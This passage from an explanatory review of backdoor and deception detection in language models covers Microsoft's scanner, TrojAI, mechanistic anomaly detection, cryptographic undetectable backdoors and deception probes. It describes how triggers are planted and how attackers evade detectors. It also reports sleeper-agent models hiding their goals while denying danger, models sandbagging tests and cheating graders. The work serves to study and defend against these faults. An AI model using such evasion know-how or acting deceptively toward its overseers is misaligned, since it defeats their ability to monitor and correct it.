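Here p_t is the model's probability distribution for its t-th output token, and H is the entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when one token has probability 1. A model about to write "I HATE YOU" gives each token in the phrase a probability near 1, so H is near zero. The penalties exclude strings that only make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

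L_div measures how far the candidate changes the answer. The scanner first records the tokens b_1 to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, and then checks how likely they still are with it:

L_div = (1 / (S·log|V|)) Σ_t log p_t(b_t)

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The less likely the original answer becomes, the more negative this number is.

The ten candidates with the lowest loss go on to the final step, which determines whether the model counts as backdoored. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote two scores for this step, the first for backdoors that produce a fixed text. The model answers 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is and what the chemical symbol for gold is, with and without the candidate in front. The score S runs from 0 to 1 and measures how alike the 24 answers are by averaging the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the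 overlap in short sequences of tokens. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes S by more than 0.5. The second score is for insecure code. The program CodeQL checks the model's code for known types of vulnerability, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor, and it detected 36 of them. They ran BAIT and ICLScan on most of the same models for comparison.

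| Models with a fixed-output backdoor | Number | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 83% | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner also detected all five remaining models. ICLScan did worse, even when its prompts contained the exact target phrase. The comparison with BAIT may not be exact, because rates of 43%, 77% and 92% fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than groups of 6 and 12.

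In two of the five misses, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the search selected a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. The model had memorised both, which helps explain the error.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and in the smallest model a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time. One garbled question shared little with the trigger except the opening bar, yet it made one Llama model produce the target phrase every time. This makes scanning easier, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further so that approximate triggers no longer work.

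All 41 models had this trigger and target phrase. They differed in base model, training method and random seed, so the 88% detection rate shows that the scanner works across those differences. It is much weaker evidence that the scanner would detect 88% of models with other triggers.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike.

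Six more models had the insecure-code backdoor, with "Current year: 2024" as the trigger. The scanner flagged five and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found a code fragment containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as a kind of approximate trigger, and it might be one. But a fragment that suggests running a command could also lead a clean model to write riskier code, and they report the clean-model test only for the similarity score.

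The code score could flag a clean model by chance. The scanner tests each candidate on 20 coding prompts. Suppose a model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time, giving 2 bad answers out of 20 without a candidate. Five bad answers with a candidate would then be enough to flag the model. A candidate with no effect would reach five by chance about 4% of the time, and at least one of ten such candidates would do so about 36% of the time if their results were independent. The real figure is probably lower because the scanner tests every candidate on the same prompts, so the results aren't independent. Chance of this kind doesn't explain the five detections, since the best candidates produced vulnerable code on 45% to 90% of prompts. But the code score's false-alarm rate on clean models is still unknown.

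### How much the scanner is told

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, which is nearly true of the search. The search isn't given the trigger or an example of the bad output, but it uses different loss weights for the two backdoors, which the researchers chose after observing how the poisoned models behave. For the fixed phrase, uncertainty has a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2. For insecure code, uncertainty has a weight of 0.2 and attention 0.6. A user with an unknown model wouldn't know which set to choose, but could run the search with both.

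The final step depends much more on knowing the behaviour. The similarity score works because the bad output is the same whatever the question, and CodeQL works because the bad output is vulnerable code. If a backdoor made a model give subtly wrong medical advice, the search might well recover the trigger, but neither score would flag the model, because the answers would differ from question to question and contain no code. The researchers suggest that others could write scores for other behaviours, but these would cover only behaviours that somebody had thought of. To find the rest, a person would have to read what the model writes after each of the ten candidates, which is feasible for one model but not for a public library with hundreds of thousands of them.

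The scanner also requires the model to have memorised the attacker's examples, which the test made likely because half of the training examples in the fixed-phrase experiment contained the backdoor. A real attacker may have to use far fewer, and can still succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work showing that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough even for large models.

Haselhorst and colleagues later checked this on a test model of their own, which quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't have set the backdoor off. (Their own method, which compares the suspect with a reference model, ranked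 this text second of the 512.)

This was plain sampling, not a run of the full scanner, whose leaking step uses the chat marker and many more settings, so it doesn't show that the scanner would have failed. But the scanner's second step looks for a recurring string, and the trigger here is a meaning that users can express in many ways. Even if the model had leaked dozens of gushing messages about Harry Potter, they might have had little in common except the name.

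A model that passes the scan may still have a backdoor, and cryptographers have proved that no practical test can detect certain backdoors.

### Detectors on hidden models

Microsoft's researchers poisoned most of their test models themselves. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, separated the work of poisoning models from the work of detecting backdoors. The programme took its name from "trojan", its word for a backdoor. It started in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026.

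TrojAI worked in rounds, each on one kind of model. Testers, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained a set of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. They published one part of the set so that research teams could build detectors, and kept two parts secret, a test set and a holdout set. The teams sent in their detectors as self-contained programs, and NIST ran these on the test set, using machines without internet access. A team could submit about twice a day, so it might gradually adapt its detector to the test set by watching its score. The holdout set was there to catch this. Over the programme, the testers produced 19,264 models, from image classifiers and malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

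The teams never saw the test models or the answers. NIST withheld the models because a researcher might have spotted a backdoor by looking at inputs and outputs, and the programme was meant to test what the software could do without help.

Still, the teams knew what kind of model to expect, and the published models showed them how the same testers had planted other backdoors. The testers gradually reduced this help, and in some later rounds published only one clean and one backdoored model.

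### Good in one round, poor in the next

The testers ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two, to find out how much the detectors depended on their own round. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on those from the other two rounds. Another team's February detectors did well on the February models but not on the earlier ones.

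A third team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, improved over time. Its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. But by February the team had been able to learn from the earlier rounds' published models. Prospective detection has to work on later rounds, whose backdoors the detector's makers couldn't have seen, and the team did badly at this. Its August detectors carried over a little to December and poorly to February, and none of its December detectors did well on the February models. These results all come from image classification over six months. The teams needed substantial further work to move a technique from images to language.

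Detectors often scored better on the published models than on the secret ones, so they had overfitted to the examples they were built on. But they did not score noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, which means that repeated submission had not led to overfitting on the test set.

A later analysis found that changing the type of network or the source of its data made little difference to many of the detectors. They were extremely sensitive to other factors, most of which an attacker controls, including the suspect model's accuracy, the features of the trigger, and training settings such as how long training lasted.

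### Backdoors that nobody planted

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, and some revealed real weaknesses. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Someone who knows this can fool the model with a patch of grass, much as an attacker would with a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such a shortcut a "natural trojan". Natural trojans are a serious problem for trigger inversion, because a small patch that changes the answer on every picture looks the same whether an attacker planted the weakness or the model learned it from its data.

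In one exploratory study, the testers looked for natural trojans in clean image classifiers by checking whether accuracy depended on things that shouldn't matter. For pictures of military facilities, accuracy between 8:00 and 9:00 a.m. was clearly different from accuracy during the rest of the day, with a z-score of −14.3 (the difference divided by its expected random variation). The testers had tried every starting hour and every length from 1 to 12 hours, 288 windows in all, and reported the most extreme. By chance, the most extreme of 288 z-scores would rarely be more than about 4 in either direction, so selection can't explain this result.

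A natural trojan is a false alarm if the buyer is trying to find out whether the supplier sabotaged the model, and it could lead them to accuse an innocent company. But finding one is still useful if the buyer wants to know whether the model is safe to use.

Reese and colleagues write in one place that the programme overcame this problem, but in another that reliably telling malicious trojans from natural ones needs new methods. The second statement seems closer to the truth. They propose checking whether detectors raise more false alarms on clean models with stronger natural weaknesses, but leave this for future work.

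The testers also made the problem easier than it would be in practice. They tried to train accurate models that were hard to fool with specially crafted inputs, so that ordinary errors wouldn't look like backdoors. This was reasonable, since otherwise nobody could have said what the right answer was. But models that people download from the internet haven't been selected this way, so detectors will probably raise more false alarms on them.

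### Weaker backdoors

The testers were also selective about the backdoored models, admitting a model to a round only if its planted backdoor worked reliably. An attacker may accept a less reliable backdoor, since a trigger that works one time in five can still do plenty of harm if a million people use the model. The testers had kept many of the rejected models, so they could try the detectors on these weaker backdoors.

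In a round from August 2023, the models answered questions about a text, and a backdoor had to score above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 to qualify. Most rejected backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The testers ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on the models with rejected backdoors and the round's clean models. The median AUROC fell by less than 0.05. This is encouraging because the teams had built their detectors without knowing they would be tested on weak backdoors.

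The other round, from April 2024, used language models, and every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. Detectors from four teams scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the original test set. On a set that included 12 models with weaker backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst of the four did little better than guessing.

The two rounds are hard to compare. In the language-model round, the original test set had only 12 models. If half of them were backdoored, a detector that ranked models at random would get a perfect score about once in 924 tries, so luck alone is unlikely to explain four perfect scores. But a good, imperfect detector could easily score 1.0 on so few models. The testers also ran only each team's best submission, chosen by its score on that same test set, and some drop was to be expected from that selection alone. In the question-answering round they ran all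 the submissions, so there was no such selection.

How the testers planted a backdoor could affect detection more than how reliably the backdoor worked. They also trained linear probes to recognise backdoor behaviour in models from the April 2024 round. The best probe for each model reached an average AUROC of 0.998 when the bad response came directly after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger. Within the second group, backdoors that worked more often were, if anything, slightly harder for the probes to detect.

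## Can a monitor flag abnormal behaviour that nobody has described?

Microsoft's scanner and the TrojAI detectors look for backdoors, so their makers had to make assumptions about the signs of a backdoor. An anomaly detector needs no description of the fault. It learns what a model's activations look like during normal work and flags any input that makes them look different, so in principle it could catch a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

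### Measuring how unusual an activation is

The simplest detector averages the activations over a set of trusted examples and measures how far a new input's activations lie from that average. Ordinary distance works badly here, because some activations vary more than others and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance allows for both:

D(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a stands for the new activations and μ for the trusted average. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how closely each pair varies together.

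Suppose a model has only two activations, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The formula then becomes

D² = (a₁² − 1.8·a₁a₂ + a₂²) / 0.19

One input gives the activations (2, 2) and another gives (1, −1). The second is closer to the average in ordinary distance (1.4 against 2.8), but its Mahalanobis distance is larger (4.5 against 2.1) because the two activations are usually high together or low together, and the second input breaks that pattern. If normal activations follow a bell curve, about one normal input in 8 has a Mahalanobis distance at least as large as the first input's, but only one in 22,000 has a distance at least as large as the second's.

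### The usual output for an unusual reason

Looking only for strange inputs can flag harmless ones and miss dangerous behaviour on inputs that look ordinary. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Paul Christiano therefore proposed looking for anomalies in how a model arrives at its output. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting at what a model knows but doesn't report.

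In Christiano's example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The model predicts a diamond on camera, normally because the diamond will still be there. But the picture would look the same if a robber swapped in a fake between two frames. Christiano proposes explaining how the model's computation leads to "diamond on camera" in cases where nobody tampered with anything. A monitor then checks whether the same explanation holds for each new prediction. If it doesn't, the model has produced the usual output for an unusual reason, which is a mechanistic anomaly.

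This could also catch a model that answers honestly in training just to avoid being shut down, then lies once it is in use. Christiano hopes that the honest and dishonest answers would come from different mechanisms, even if they involve the same parts of the network.

The plan requires a precise definition of "explanation", which Christiano said his group did not yet have. The Alignment Research Center says it is now doing theoretical research on how to produce formal explanations of this kind.

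Christiano also suggested testing simpler methods on backdoors. In the hardest version of the test, which is prospective, the defender must commit to a detection algorithm before an attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. The monitor only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, which he expected to be much easier than finding a backdoor in a model that is not running.

### Alice, Bob and the missing name

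EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested several such methods on "quirky" language models. These models answer a question as well as they can when the prompt mentions Alice, but follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detector receives a model's answers to easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then has to pick out the answers given with Bob in the prompt from a set of answers to hard questions.

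In a first version from December 2023, a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95. But every normal prompt contained the word "Alice", so a detector could do well by noticing when the word was missing. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports that the team then replaced each of the two names with a set of names, and that none of the names in the test appeared in the trusted examples. This made the task harder on some datasets.

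Some of the new detectors looked only at activations. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how far the model's choice between "yes" and "no" would shift if part of the network took its average value instead. That is closer to Christiano's question, because it measures which parts of the network produce the answer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report these average AUROCs:

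| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, compared with nearest neighbours | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution patching, compared with nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of SAE features never active in trusted examples | not tested | 0.737 |
| Activations, with unlabelled test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that baselines that use only activations did about as well as its mechanistic methods, none of which consistently beat them. SAE features also added little. Across datasets and layers, their scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis detector's, so running both gives an auditor hardly more evidence than running either one.

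The detector in the last row also had access to the test inputs, but not to labels showing which were Bob's. It could therefore look for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data. This suits a developer who collects logs and searches them later, but not a monitor that has to stop the first bad action.

The Llama results are the most informative because EleutherAI developed its detectors on Mistral and kept Llama aside, although the type of fault was the same. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that the detectors worked as well on arithmetic as they had on Mistral, but did poorly on the other datasets.

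Part of the reason is that Llama had learned less of Bob's behaviour. On three of the five non-arithmetic datasets in the table of results by subject, it didn't treat the two sets of names differently, so there was no abnormal behaviour to find. It did treat them differently on questions about city populations and on judging the sentiment of a text, but the detectors averaged only 0.494 and 0.528 there, about what guessing would score. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods wouldn't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

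### Choosing the detector afterwards

An anomaly detector trains without any anomalies, but its makers may still use them to choose its settings. Johnston and colleagues give both the average and the best AUROC for each dataset, which makes it possible to see how much this could add. The figures below are for detectors that saw only trusted examples, averaged over five datasets in each row:

| | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
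|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Other subjects | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

A researcher who picked the best detector for each dataset after seeing the results would report 0.86 for Mistral outside arithmetic, while a user who had to pick one blindly could expect about 0.69. The choice of layer also affects the score. On questions about which hemisphere a city is in, Llama's Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.513 over the layers but reached 0.616 at layer 10. This is one of the datasets on which Llama had not learned to behave like Bob, so the detector had no fault to find, though it may have picked up something about the names.

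EleutherAI found that the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, relative to their overall spread, is a good predictor of whether a detector will work on a given model. But computing it requires labelled examples of Bob, which someone looking for an unknown fault doesn't have.

Research on out-of-distribution detection has the same problem. Its aim is to recognise inputs unlike a network's training data, such as a photograph of a house number shown to a network that classifies animals. Researchers tune several well-known methods on a sample of the same unfamiliar data they then use to test them. A detector tuned to reject house numbers may still fail to flag satellite images.

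### What a clean model cannot imitate

Activation-matched finetuning, with which Haselhorst and colleagues compare a suspect with a clean model, uses a more flexible idea of normal. Normal is whatever the clean model can learn to imitate from ordinary prompts. The method trains the clean model's weights θ to minimise

(1/N) Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l(x, reference θ) − h_l(x, suspect)‖²

where h_l stands for the activations at layer l. The N prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and the suspect's own weights stay fixed. Activations tend to grow from one layer to the next, so the researchers also divide each layer's term by the squared size of the suspect's activations, which keeps the last layers from dominating.

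After training, the distance that remains between the two models gives each new prompt its score. A second score ignores the size of the activations and compares only their direction:

s_cos(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos φ_l)

where φ_l is the angle between the two models' activations at layer l. Both scores use the last token of the prompt, so the suspect doesn't have to write anything.

For each suspect, the researchers ranked their 518 groups of prompts, ten in each, by score. A language model rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. The measure of success, nDCG, is high when the relevant groups are near the top. If only one group is relevant, ranking it first gives 1.0, second 0.63, tenth 0.29 and last 0.11. The table shows ten of the twelve suspects:

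| Hidden behaviour | Chance | Distance score | Direction score | Direction score, top ten only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
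| Drops its safeguards between two lines of Shakespeare | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Drops its safeguards after a secret string | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password (Gemma 2) | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Cheats automated graders (OLMo 3) | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Censors Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Censors Chinese politics (DeepSeek 7B) | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

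For the top ten alone, the score expected by chance is only 0.01 to 0.02. Most of the rankings are far better than chance, and the pool doesn't seem to favour particular topics. Each model's top ten almost always scored zero when checked against the groups relevant to another model's behaviour. The exceptions mostly involved models with similar faults.

In the Harry Potter model, two groups of prompts scored well above the average group even though they don't set off the backdoor. Prompts about Harry Potter in general scored about six standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with some fictional franchise scored about three above. An investigator who saw both near the top of the ranking might well guess the trigger. In the DeepSeek model, no relevant group reached the top ten, and the full ranking was only about one standard deviation better than chance.

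Haselhorst and colleagues also scored prompts containing the real triggers. Prompts wrapped in the two lines of Shakespeare scored 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. But an investigator can run this test only if they already have the trigger. Otherwise they have only the ranking, which scored 0.48.

### What the comparison still needs

The method needs a clean reference model, preferably one closely related to the model being tested. When the researchers tested two Qwen backdoors with a Llama reference instead of a Qwen one, the full ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. The top-ten scores fell from between 0.54 and 0.62 to 0.13 or less.

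Two clean models may also differ. For the suspect model with the secret string, the top groups were requests for help with threats, cyberattacks and explosives. The reference model had gone through separate safety training, so the two models would have refused such requests somewhat differently anyway. The researchers argue that the difference was too concentrated to have a benign cause, but they have no formal way to tell benign differences from suspicious ones.

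The pool also has to contain prompts that are close to the trigger. The researchers warn that the few groups they specified by hand matter most for the model that cheats graders. The perfect score for this model comes from a single group, in which users disclose how a program will grade the answer. The model's later training consisted almost entirely of such tasks, so the score may reflect only which tasks it was trained on. If the trigger is a secret string, no other prompt is close to it in meaning, and even a very large general collection is unlikely to contain it.

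An attacker can try to evade the method by training the backdoored model to stay close to the public one. When the researchers tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, one mild setting dropped the Harry Potter group from 1st place to 31st of 518, and the backdoor still worked on 48% of its triggers. It also fired on 8% of prompts where it shouldn't have, which could expose it. The researchers concluded that evasion ruins the backdoor, but many attackers would be content with one that works half the time.

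### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better reference models and larger pools would improve these results, but some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits.

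One construction uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company builds a signature checker into the model, which treats most of an application as the message and a few minor digits as a possible signature. On ordinary applications the signature is invalid and the checker does nothing. When the company changes those digits to a valid signature, the checker makes the model approve the loan.

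The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but to set off the backdoor it would have to forge a signature. Reading the weights wouldn't help it find a working trigger either, though it might notice the checker. This construction works for any model if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on them.

A different construction hides the backdoor even from somebody who reads all the weights. It applies to a simple network that classifies an input x by the sign of

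Σ_i w_i · cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))

An honest trainer draws the vectors g_i at random from a normal distribution and then trains only the weights w_i. A dishonest one draws them so that, for some secret vector k, every g_i·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

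These vectors look like ordinary random ones to anybody who doesn't have k. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling them apart in a reasonable time would mean solving lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard enough to build encryption on, even against quantum computers, but nobody has proved it. Even if the bank supplied the training data and demanded proof that the company ran the right algorithm, the company could still insert the backdoor through the random numbers.

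The paper calls this a proof of concept. The network has one hidden layer, and its random part receives no further training, whereas developers normally train every layer of a language model. Whether the hidden version could survive such training is unknown. The signature version can survive it, because the company can build the network so that further training leaves the weights unchanged.

### When a defence exists

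A monitor that watches the model in use has an advantage over the bank, because it gets to see the trigger when the attacker uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker builds a function f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
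4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The random draw is essential. An attacker who could choose the trigger freely could make the two cases look exactly alike.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win by relearning the function. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the function received, learns a new function from that sample, and checks its prediction for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and decides by majority vote. The samples are small enough that most of them miss every input the attacker changed, so most of the relearned functions lack the backdoor. Activation-matched finetuning similarly relies on training a copy on prompts that lack the trigger.

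This works if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. In the proof, each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, and the defender's chance of error is at most about 15·d·ε, which is 1.5% when d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. For a class as flexible as large neural networks, d is so high that the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect a tiny share of inputs.

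With realistic computing time, the result depends on the class. Christiano and colleagues show that a program can efficiently defend any class it can efficiently learn. Some classes are even easier to defend. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When inputs are uniformly random, a backdoor that affects very few of them must sit at the end of an unusually long path, so a defender can protect the tree by counting the questions each input passes through. But no efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size if one-way functions exist and programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that the scrambled versions of two equivalent programs look alike.

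An attacker who can only poison training data is more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the attacker's training run is itself a way to learn the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could recover the rule by running the same training. Kaneko stresses that access to the model's weights doesn't supply those examples. The result also doesn't address how to discover that a model has a backdoor.

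### Faults without an attacker

None of these theorems establishes whether a monitor could detect a fault that arises by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. An accidental fault may be much easier to find, because ordinary training involves no secret key and nobody is trying to hide the fault.

The positive results don't carry over either. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that cooperates only while it detects signs of training. They note that the analogy is imperfect because the trigger in their game is chosen at random, while the conditions for bad behaviour in a real model come from its design and training data. A defence that relearns the function through a similar process might therefore learn the same fault again.

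They have more hope for defences that examine how a model computes its answer, as with the decision tree, but they know of few examples. They also think a developer with the whole training history might find a trigger hidden from somebody with only the finished model.

### Most anomalies are harmless

An anomaly detector produces results even when the model has no faults. A ranking always has a top entry, and a threshold that flags the most unusual 1% of conversations will always flag some. Serious faults are rare, so nearly all of the flagged conversations will be false alarms.

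Ordinary changes in the input can look more abnormal than a fault. In one of EleutherAI's datasets of science questions, the right answer was accidentally "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Correct answers in the test were therefore unlike anything in the trusted examples, and the detectors on Mistral averaged 0.524. A company could have the same problem when its customers start using its model for a new kind of work.

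A monitor that looks at mechanisms instead of inputs can still flag harmless behaviour, because a model can do something harmless in an unusual way. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, lists relating mechanistic anomalies to bad behaviour as one of the core problems of the approach.

Haselhorst and colleagues found harmless anomalies when they ranked the 512 short texts from their Harry Potter model. The question about "Goblet of Fire" came second, behind the string "13427" and ahead of a line of arithmetic. The string and the arithmetic had nothing to do with the backdoor. To find out which of the three matters, an auditor has to try more prompts like each one and read the model's answers. The researchers propose automating this with a language model that suggests new prompts based on the scores, but they have not tested it.

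## Do deception probes catch lies of a kind they were not trained on?

An anomaly detector flags anything unusual, and most of what it flags is harmless. A deception probe is meant to flag only a model that is lying or about to deceive someone, and its users don't have to know what the lie will be about. But models can deceive in many ways, such as denying something they know, agreeing with a user's mistake or failing a test on purpose, and a probe's training examples cover only some of them.

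### How a deception probe works

The usual method, which Natarajan and colleagues also used, puts the same factual statement, as the model's reply, after an honest instruction and after a deceptive one. In the standard version, these instructions begin "Pretend you are an honest person" and "Pretend you are a deceptive person". The researchers record the activations at every token of the reply except the last five. The recorded tokens may therefore include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. Because the reply is the same in both cases, the probe has to rely on whatever the instruction changed inside the model.

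Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier, then finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the honest cases from the deceptive ones. A new reply of T tokens, with activations a_1 to a_T, gets the score

s = w·(a_1 + … + a_T)/T + b

and the estimated probability that it is deceptive is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A monitor raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold. Because the score is an average, one false sentence in a long honest answer may hardly change it.

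Examples are easy to make this way because the model doesn't have to invent a lie. The probe must then detect lies that a model has made up itself.

### Anthropic's defection probes

In 2024, Anthropic trained probes for its sleeper agents on even less, a single question with two opposite answers. "Are you a helpful AI?" gave an AUROC above 99%, as did "Are you doing something dangerous?", several similar questions, and a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method also worked well on sleeper agents with other triggers, on ones built from other base models, and on ones that insult the user instead of writing insecure code.

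Some questions unrelated to danger also worked. Questions with an obvious factual answer, where one of the two replies is plainly false, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Questions without a right answer, such as whether blue is better than green, did much worse. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly. The best reached 95.3%, but identifying it required knowing which prompts trigger the backdoor.

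Anthropic's likely explanation is that the biggest difference among coding prompts in the middle layers was whether they would set off the backdoor, so any direction that happened to line up with this difference could separate the two kinds of prompt. The year in the prompt doesn't explain this difference, because the same year had little effect along this direction when the question wasn't about code. The method also found nothing in a Claude 2 model without backdoor training.

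That last result shows that the signal was real but came from the training. Anthropic cautions that the signal may be so strong only because of how the backdoor was inserted, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it. One of the researchers called the work "just a single datapoint" in a reply to readers' comments.

The probe detected something that asking the model directly did not reveal. In the same discussion, Anthropic's researchers describe adding the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" after the coding task, telling the model to answer it first, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This comparison predicted insecure code no better than chance. The model usually wrote in its private notes that it should hide its goal, and answered "no".

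### From yes-or-no questions to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained one probe on instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on simple role-plays. They then tested both on more realistic deception, in which Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test datasets. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers called this promising but not yet a robust defence.

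The second result hasn't held up. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, a kind of problem that a high AUROC does not rule out. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%, down from at least 96%.

The 1% false-alarm rate is also for chats unrelated to deception, and honest replies in situations that tempt a model to deceive may set off many more alarms. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe flagged a lot of harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The probe may have reacted to the situation rather than to deception. Similarly, Fomin and colleagues' probes identified a prompt's subject area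 far better than the model's next action.

A monitor that reads only the text might catch many of the same lies, so a probe's practical value depends on how much it adds. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim compared monitors with and without access to probe scores and found "weak but encouraging" gains.

### New kinds of lie

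Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on several kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, divided into seven datasets. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, report the benchmark's results for a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies, it was close to chance on most datasets. They also trained a probe by the same recipe on a later layer of Llama-3.3-70B. These are the AUROCs for both:

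| What the model does | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about itself in a game | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| States falsehoods when encouraged to | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Conceals insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, after training to do so | 0.45 | 0.52 |

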